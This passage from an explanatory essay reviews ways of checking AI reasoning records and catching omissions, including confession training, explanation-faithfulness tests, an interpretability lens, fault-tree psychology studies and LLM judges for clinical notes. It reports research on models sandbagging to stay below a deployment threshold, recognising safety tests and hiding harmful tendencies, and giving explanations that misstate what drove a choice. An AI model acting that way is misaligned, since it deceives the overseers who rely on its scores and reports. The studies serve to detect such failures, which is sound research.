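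Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. A separate model sorted the confessions by how they treated the bad behaviour. The best kind named an objective that the behaviour had violated and marked it as failed. Others mentioned the behaviour elsewhere, such as under uncertainties, expressed uncertainty about whether it had occurred, omitted it, or denied it. Training made the best kind considerably more common when the model had misbehaved. It changed little when the model had behaved well, since most confessions were already accurate then.

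Results seemed to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The model had read that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. When the researchers read the apparent failures, they found that most were borderline, because the model had admitted to submitting wrong answers but had not explicitly said that it did so to stay below 50%. These confessions were accurate, but they did not state the model's reason for answering wrongly, which is what faithfulness concerns.

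Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with chains of thought on tests involving the influence of a hint or bias. In many cases, a monitoring model that read the confession was worse at detecting the influence than one that read the chain of thought, though in others the confession helped. They consider these tests a poor match for confessions, because confessions concern wrongdoing and following a hint may break no instruction. They also note that a rigid report may not reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about.

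### A field for influences

A structured record could have a required field for influences on the answer. The van record might then include "The firm's message said that its accountant prefers buying." The final answers in Young's study rarely mentioned hints, but no one had asked the models to mention them, so a direct question might produce many more disclosures.

None of these experiments tested an influences field. A model could fill one in with "none", or list everything in the prompt that might have mattered. The long list would score well on the ordinary hint test, which counts only the cases where the hint changed the answer. In the invented example, suppose the model lists the hint in 54 of the 60 cases where the answer changed, a disclosure rate of 90%. If it also lists the hint in 108 of the 120 cases where the hint didn't change the answer, the rate there is 90% too, and a reader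 who sees the hint in the field learns nothing about whether it affected the answer. A fair test would have to report both rates.

The wording of an entry also affects how easily people can test it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) separates explanations that researchers can check by querying the model again from free-form ones that they can't. "The accountant's view played a part" is hard to test, but anyone can test "Without the accountant's remark, the advice would be to lease" by deleting the remark and asking again. Even a confirmed prediction wouldn't justify trusting the model's entries in general, because faithfulness in that study varied greatly between models and tasks.

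### Changing a premise

According to the van record's uncertainty field, the advice changes if the resale price falls below $10,800. A user can test this prediction by asking again with resale prices of $10,900 and $10,700. Buying would then cost $21,500 and $21,700 respectively, while leasing costs $21,600, so the system should recommend buying in the first case and leasing in the second. If it recommends buying both times, the sums in the record probably didn't determine its advice. If its advice changes as predicted, the record has passed a fairly demanding test, since a vague preference for ownership would be unlikely to flip between those two prices.

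*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answer to a similar question. The test covers 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. Five other models then predict what it will say about a second patient from the same dataset, who differs from the first in at most two respects, such as age. Each makes the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation reveals how the model decides, it should improve the predictions.

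The researchers measure the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82%, for instance, the result is 7 ÷ 25, or 28%. A perfect explanation would score 100%, and one that made the predictions worse would score below zero.

Explanations raised accuracy for every model tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The gains were between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Any capable writer can supply sensible reasons for an answer, but this extra benefit suggests that the explanations also contain some information about the model that wrote them.

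Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the second answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A record of the first answer could have listed the equal numbers as a premise and the principle as an assumption, and both entries would have looked sound. Only the second answer showed that the choice depended on something other than the stated reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

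In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but about equally common whether or not sex, race or age changed. Models therefore didn't seem to be hiding their biases in general. Mayne and colleagues think the failures mostly happen because models struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts.

A poorly chosen second question can spoil the test. If it changes only one fact, it may not reveal how the model combines several. If software edits the facts freely, it may create a patient whose medical details make no sense together. And if the second question is too far from the first, the predictor has to guess what other information the model will use. Mayne and colleagues mention an explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more grams. That explanation doesn't help anyone predict how the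 model will compare a pea with a dollar bill, unless they know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Using real cases that differ in one or two respects avoids the worst of these problems.

Each model answered each question once, so some changes in its answers may have been due to chance. A correct prediction shows that the explanation describes the model's behaviour on similar questions, but not how the model computed the answer, because two different computations can produce the same advice at $10,900 and at $10,700. A user can also change only the premises that someone has thought of, so tests on the listed figures would not reveal the missing loan, although a source document such as a loan agreement could.

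A stricter test changes the reasoning instead of the question. Young describes earlier work by Lanham and colleagues, who truncated, paraphrased or inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Claude models to see whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the reasoning text much more in some tasks than in others. With a structured record, a tester could replace the resale price in the assumption field and let the model continue. This works only if the model writes the record before it gives the advice.

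### Comparing the record with the model's internal state

Researchers can also examine the model's computation. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one layer at a time. The last list determines the next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for translating the lists in the middle layers into words.

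The lens estimates which words a list of numbers inclines the model to write, now or later. To build it, the researchers calculate how a small change in the numbers at one layer would alter the numbers at the last layer. They average these effects over many positions in a thousand passages of text, so the result reflects the model's general tendencies and not the needs of one passage. This gives a matrix, J, for each layer. For a list of numbers *h* from that layer, the reading is

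softmax(W × norm(J × *h*))

J converts *h* into the form used by the last layer, and "norm" rescales it. W is the model's own table for scoring every token (a word or part of a word) it could write, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher then reads the few most probable tokens.

These tokens can name things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes showed that the model represented the situation as a test. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick".

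Someone auditing the van advice could look for a similar mismatch. If readings taken before the model wrote its table contained many words about ownership and none about cost, the sums would seem to have been added after the model had settled on its answer. But a word in the readings doesn't prove that the concept influenced the answer. To show that it did, researchers have to remove the corresponding pattern and see what changes. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns that represented being tested, the model showed some harmful tendencies it had concealed, which is good evidence that those patterns had affected its behaviour.

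The lens gives only a partial view, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. In its basic form it detects only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. It also produces a list of words rather than claims like those in a record, so "resale" near the top of the list would be compatible with both the record's assumption about the resale price and the opposite assumption.

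A deeper limit is that the lens detects only content that the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues find that most of the model's processing lies outside this part. A preference learned in training could affect the advice through that other processing, and the lens might miss it just as the record does. Finding no suspicious words is therefore weak evidence that the record is faithful.

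Wang, He and colleagues (2026) automate the comparison in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. Their system, VERITAS, uses a similar projection to follow concepts through the layers at each token of the chain of thought, and a classifier uses the resulting patterns to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. They report that it also works on other datasets and model designs. However, such a classifier learns from labelled examples, and Young's two judges show how much those labels can differ.

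These methods need the model's internal numbers, which a firm using a closed model through a website doesn't have, so it would have to rely on the developer or an outside evaluator. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the model's architecture. Developers did part of this in early 2026, when they shared raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot risk assessment.

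## Finding what the record leaves out

A record can be faithful to a model's reasoning and still omit something important that the model never considered. The reader then has to notice what is missing. Decades before language models existed, psychologists were measuring how badly people do this.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave college students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and mischief, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Some students saw a version with three of the six named branches missing. The instructions included a warning that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

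A student who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". Students with the full tree put 39% of failures down to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8% down to other problems. Without those three branches, "other" should therefore have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the figures for two pruned trees, and for professional mechanics who saw one of them:

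| Readers | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the remaining branches. Among the students, for instance, the battery's share of failures rose from 26% to 43%. So an incomplete record may do more harm than leaving a gap, because readers give extra weight to what it mentions. A second experiment found the same effect, and people with a pruned tree also thought a starting failure was less likely overall. By the same logic, a list that omits half of a plan's risks could make the whole plan look safer.

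The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, because on the tree that both groups saw, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students. But there were only 29 mechanics across the two versions of the tree, and they still left more than half of the missing share unaccounted for.

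The abstract of *Fault Trees* (1978) also reports that a branch seemed more important when the researchers split it into two. A record that splits one doubt into two entries might therefore make it seem more important than a doubt with a single entry.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) later tested three explanations. Readers may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which category a cause belongs in (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have listed what matters (credibility). They found that availability broadly threatened such estimates and that ambiguity sometimes added to the problem. Clearer labels can reduce ambiguity, but someone else has to supply the causes a reader can't think of.

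### Asking a language model instead

Language models did poorly in early tests of finding omissions, though they seem suited to the task because they can compare long texts without fatigue. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. An ordinary program for comparing files could find the missing lines almost perfectly.

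The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model listed with the share of its listed lines that really were missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning did best, averaging 71.2% across the three kinds of document. No model scored above 40% on code. When the researchers instead inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code, three models found nearly all of them in the poems and scored at least 86% on the code. The same models scored about 57 points lower on omissions.

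Fu and colleagues suspect that attention makes models overlook missing lines. Attention is the mechanism through which each word draws on other words in a transformer, the design behind most language models. It compares a "query" from one word with "keys" from the others, and a missing line has no key for the query to match. To test the idea, they put a marker wherever they had removed a line, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since marking the gaps would also help a person find the missing lines faster.

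Those models are out of date, and current ones may well do better at comparing two versions of a poem. Most omissions are harder to find, because nobody has a complete version to compare the record with. More recent work on clinical notes studies this harder problem.

### Five hundred pairs of clinical notes

Many clinics use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's file. The physician should check the draft, but few institutions can study every note closely. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them for the project.

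The cheap alternative is an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether such judges can find omissions. In three human audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of scribes' errors. The lead author is affiliated with Composo, a company that uses this kind of judge in production. The team therefore has a commercial interest, although one of the judges that did badly was its own.

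The researchers needed notes with a known gap, and couldn't assume that notes by clinicians were complete. They examined 98 from two public collections, and every one differed materially from the transcript of its own consultation. In one collection, over half of the discrepancies were missing facts. The researchers therefore built their own answer key:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, and three other models audited the list.
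2. The researchers used the list to repair the note, which gave them a clean version.
3. They made a flawed copy by removing one fact, or by adding or altering something.
4. For the removals, a panel of models checked that the fact had gone and that the note still read naturally.

Step 4 rejected many of the copies, largely because clinical notes state the same fact in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 71 passed. In the finished set of 500 pairs of notes, the flawed copy omits content in 298 pairs and adds or alters content in 202.

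The main measure is a paired score. A judge gets one point for rating the flawed note below its clean version, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise, and the score is the average over all pairs. Guessing at random would score about 0.5, and giving every note the same rating would score exactly 0.5. For example, one judge rated the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and rated both notes the same in 63%, so its score was 0.27 + 0.63 ÷ 2, or 0.585.

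Fox and colleagues tried eight simple judges. All of them checked that the transcript supported the note, and some also looked for missing information. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a rating from 0 to 10, and either answered once or combined the results of eight answers. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

Even these scores overstate how well the judges would do in a clinic, which has only one version of each note. On single notes, none of the eight judges flagged notes with an omission much more often than clean ones. The two that flagged most often caught 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also flagged 32% of the clean ones.

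These judges all used a GPT model. With a Gemini model, two of the designs again did much better on added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). But one of them caught about 20% of omissions on single notes while flagging no more than 3.6% of clean ones. The gap between the two kinds of error therefore seems fairly general, but how badly a judge does on a single note depends on the model.

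### Physicians miss both kinds of error

People who read AI drafts might have the same blind spot. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this by having 20 primary care physicians review 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, as described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians corrected them before sending the replies.

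According to epocrates, most of the participants, between 13 and 15, failed to deal adequately with the errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors.

The physicians missed most omissions, but they missed most other errors too. With only four faulty drafts, the experiment couldn't detect a moderate difference between the two kinds of error. The physicians' detection rates also aren't comparable with the judges' rates, because the judges had a transcript and the physicians had no such source document. Still, the automated judge misses omissions in particular, and this result gives little reason to expect a physician reviewing after it to find the ones it missed.

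### Rewording, voting and optimisation

Telling the simple judges to look for missing information made them flag more notes with omissions, but they also flagged more clean notes and got no better at telling the two apart.

The instructions for the company's production judge included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line didn't help, and the paired score fell from 0.518 to 0.505. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the score to 0.556, and the judge caught 26% of omissions, up from 16%, with no increase in false alarms. This was the only wording change that clearly helped, but the judge still flagged 12% of clean notes, and the paired score stayed close to chance.

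Voting also helped little, with a largest gain of about 0.05. Asking a judge eight times removes some of the random variation in its answers, but if the judge cannot detect that a fact is missing, eight answers contain hardly more information than one.

Finally, the researchers let a program called GEPA rewrite the prompts. It runs a prompt on examples, reads a description of what went wrong, writes a new version and keeps it if the score improves. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations GEPA used to decide which changes to keep, but 2.3 points lower on 47 consultations GEPA had not used. The gain on the first 20 was not statistically significant, so the rewrite probably never improved the prompt.

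However, the judges in all these tests had no reasoning budget, and their answers could be at most 1,024 tokens long. One of GEPA's prompts told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each in the note, which takes more space than that. The prompt seemed useless until the researchers gave the judge a reasoning budget, and it then became one of their two best detectors. The failure of optimisation may therefore reflect the search conditions as much as the limits of what a prompt can achieve.

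### One question for each fact

Fox and colleagues think the question "Is anything missing?" is hard for a judge to answer because an omission leaves no text to examine. "Does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?" is much easier because the judge knows what to look for and can answer yes or no.

The first method, a pipeline, turns the open question into many closed ones. One call to a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second call audits the list and grades how serious omitting each fact would be. The pipeline then checks whether each fact is in the note. The second method is GEPA's prompt, which contains instructions for a similar procedure in a single call.

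A separate comparison on a subset of the pairs shows how much of the gain comes from the list itself. A plain judge scored 0.570. It scored 0.634 when its prompt included the pipeline's list of facts but it still gave one rating for the whole note. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a verdict on each fact, scored 0.786. The list therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement, and judging each fact separately accounted for the rest. This is some of the best evidence for separate fields, although it comes from a machine reader.

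| Judge | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simple judges | 0.79–0.94 | 0.50–0.63 |
| The company's production judge | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Single call that lists the facts first, with room to reason | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Pipeline with a verdict on each fact | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The pipeline detects omissions better than additions and alterations, while the other judges do the reverse. Its score is the share of listed facts that the note contains, so an invented addition doesn't lower it. A clinic using the pipeline would still need another judge to check for false statements.

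How the pipeline turns its verdicts into a warning also makes a large difference. It checks about 38 facts per note, so losing one lowers the average by less than three points. On the same subset, clean notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission 92.9%, so a threshold could barely separate them. Fox and colleagues got much better results by flagging a note if any fact graded critical was absent. With the same verdicts and the same rate of false alarms, this rule caught 20.6% of omissions, compared with 7.6% for the average.

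On the full set, the pipeline with this rule caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. The single call caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. It costs less than 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but it returns only a low score. The pipeline names the missing fact, which a physician can check in seconds.

The single call's advantage needs careful interpretation, because a plain prompt with the same reasoning budget had almost the same paired score on omissions. GEPA's prompt was usable because it tended to produce scores of 10 out of 10 for clean notes, so any lower score could count as a flag. Nobody tested whether the plain prompt would do the same.

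A more basic objection is that the test favours the pipeline, since the researchers built the answer key by listing facts from transcripts, as the pipeline does. They reply that a cruder method, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, had similar paired scores on omissions. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without revealing which verdict came from which, and the physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. But the physician is one of the paper's authors, and no outside clinician has yet confirmed that the omissions in the test matter in practice.

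Both methods almost always failed when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline caught none and the single call caught four. These omissions can still matter, because the remaining mention was usually under a different heading. For example, if an allergy appears in the treatment plan but not in the allergy list, another physician who checks only the list could miss it.

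### What an unflagged record tells a reader

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 records, 200 of which have an omission, and the two methods perform as they did in the test.

| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Records with an omission that it flags | 49 | 74 |
| Sound records that it flags | 22 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 60% |
| Unflagged records | 929 | 876 |
| Unflagged records with an omission | 151 (16%) | 126 (14%) |

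The single call's flags are useful, because three in five lead to a real omission. The lack of a flag is much less useful, because it lowers the chance that a record contains an omission only from 20% to 14%. An interface that put a green tick on the 876 unflagged records would mislead readers about 126 of them.

A flag is also less reliable when omissions are rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 records had an omission, the single call would flag 18 of them along with 59 sound records, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

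These calculations assume that the rates carry over to a new setting, and so far they haven't. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had an omission verified by a panel of models. The single call caught 85% of those 87 but also flagged 44% of the others, while the pipeline caught 52% and flagged 22%. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been omissions that the panel missed. With a stricter threshold chosen for these notes, the single call caught 32% and wrongly flagged 5%, which is close to its performance in the test. A clinic would have to find such a threshold on its own notes before relying on the method.

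### Coverage is only as good as the list

The pipeline's average is an example of a more general measure, coverage, which is the share of an independent list of required items that a record contains:

coverage = required items in the record ÷ all required items on the list

The list is independent if its author didn't derive it from the record, since a derived list would share the record's gaps.

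Suppose a decision has 40 material facts and the list has 36 of them. A record that contains 34 of the 36 has coverage of 94%. It may also include any of the four unlisted facts, so it contains between 34 and 38 of the 40, or 85% to 95%. If everything on the list is material, the guaranteed minimum is the record's coverage multiplied by the list's completeness, here 34/36 × 36/40 = 85%. A record that contains every item on this list is guaranteed to contain only 90% of the material facts, and the fact that would reverse the decision may be among the other four.

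Measuring how complete a list is requires a more complete list to compare it with. Fox and colleagues had one for some consultations because people had written them around a prepared set of facts. Their extraction method recovered 646 of the 650 facts. Real consultations don't come with such a set.

Someone also has to decide which facts are material. When two models graded how serious it would be to lose each fact, they agreed barely more than by chance (0.18 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). With written grading rules, agreement rose to 0.66, although the researchers had also changed one of the models and the set of facts. A coverage percentage therefore depends on a series of judgements that it doesn't show.

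Even a complete list of what a transcript contains can't include what the physician forgot to ask. *Leveraging LLM to identify missed information in patient-physician communication* checked consultations against a separate list of what a physician needs to know to assess a common cold. In 19% of them, the physician hadn't collected information about the patient's daily habits, which can include smoking and drinking. A note of such a visit could match the transcript exactly and still lack something the next physician needs. The study found no significant effect on diagnosis, but the researchers think their data may have been too unbalanced to reveal one.

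Omissions are even harder to find in open-ended advice, because no transcript contains everything that bears on the decision. A list drawn from the conversation about the van would also have missed the loan, so the required items have to come from other sources, such as experienced buyers or records of what went wrong in similar decisions. Even a complete list of relevant facts would not reveal a concealed influence on the answer.

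### Checklists

Writing such a list in advance is the most direct remedy, but how well it works depends heavily on the kind of list. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) studied scientists who checked AI-written answers about their own papers. In one case, a model described how engineers had tested an array of 185 microphones before putting it into service. The expert called the answer "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main test, from which the team learned most of what it knew.

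The researchers drew up a list of 20 kinds of error, in seven categories, from 68 pairs of questions and answers. They then watched ten other scientists evaluate answers, and the list seemed to help them notice problems they had overlooked, mainly subtle fabrications and faulty citations. The scientists noticed incomplete answers without the list, presumably because they had written the papers and knew what should be there. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, so we can't tell how large the benefit was.

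With a list of error types, readers still have to judge whether an answer is incomplete, which is roughly the question the judges couldn't answer. Readers who don't know the subject probably need a list of what the answer should contain, such as "how the buyer will pay" or "drug allergies". The items should be specific, but the list needn't be very long. In tests by Fox and colleagues, a method that checked about 62 facts per consultation scored much better on omissions than one with a 25-item checklist, but no better than one with about 39.

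A checklist leaves things out, as the tree for the car that wouldn't start did. That example suggests that a reader who has ticked every item may think less about what isn't on the list. A last line for "anything else" probably won't be enough, since the students had one and made little use of it.

### A second author

A second person or model can write a separate list for each case, which helps with decisions too unusual for a standard checklist. That person or model should finish the list before seeing the record, as the pipeline's first model did, because someone who has read the record will tend to think of the same things.

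Comparing two independent lists also gives a rough estimate of how many facts both have missed. Suppose one author lists 20 material facts, another lists 18, and 15 appear on both lists. The second author found 15 of the first author's 20, or 75%. If the second author's 18 are also 75% of all the material facts, there are 24 in total. Together the authors have found 23, so about one is still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second.

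This works only if the authors miss things independently, and two language models trained on similar text may not. If neither thinks of financing, their lists will agree closely and the estimate will be too low. A person with experience of similar decisions would cost more than a second model but is more likely to miss different things.

The evidence on how much a second author adds is only indirect. Fox and colleagues found that the single call caught at least one omission in 77 of 112 consultations, and the two methods together did so in 84. They didn't report how many clean notes the combination would flag, which a clinic would need to know before paying for both.

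### Fields that say "none found"

The easiest remedy is to ban blank fields. An empty allergy field could mean that the patient has no allergies, that the physician didn't ask, or that the scribe lost the answer. Requiring a statement replaces the gap with a claim that someone can check, much as the markers in AbsenceBench gave the models something to find.

An entry that says "none found" should also state what the model searched. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the search was too narrow. Another program can test "No allergies mentioned; searched the transcript" because it is a claim only about the transcript, whereas "no known allergies" is a claim about the patient.

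Compulsory fields create a risk that the model will fill them with something false. In a related study by Fox and colleagues, two of three commercial scribes produced notes of telephone consultations that described a physical examination. The researchers don't blame the format, but a required heading for examination findings could plausibly encourage this. Designers should therefore give the model a true entry it can use instead, such as "not examined: telephone consultation".

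No experiment seems to have tested whether such entries help people notice omissions, and the entries can cover only topics the designer thought of. They combine well with the other remedies, because each item on a checklist or a second author's list can become a field that the model must fill in. If the allergy field reads "not discussed", the physician knows to ask the patient before prescribing.
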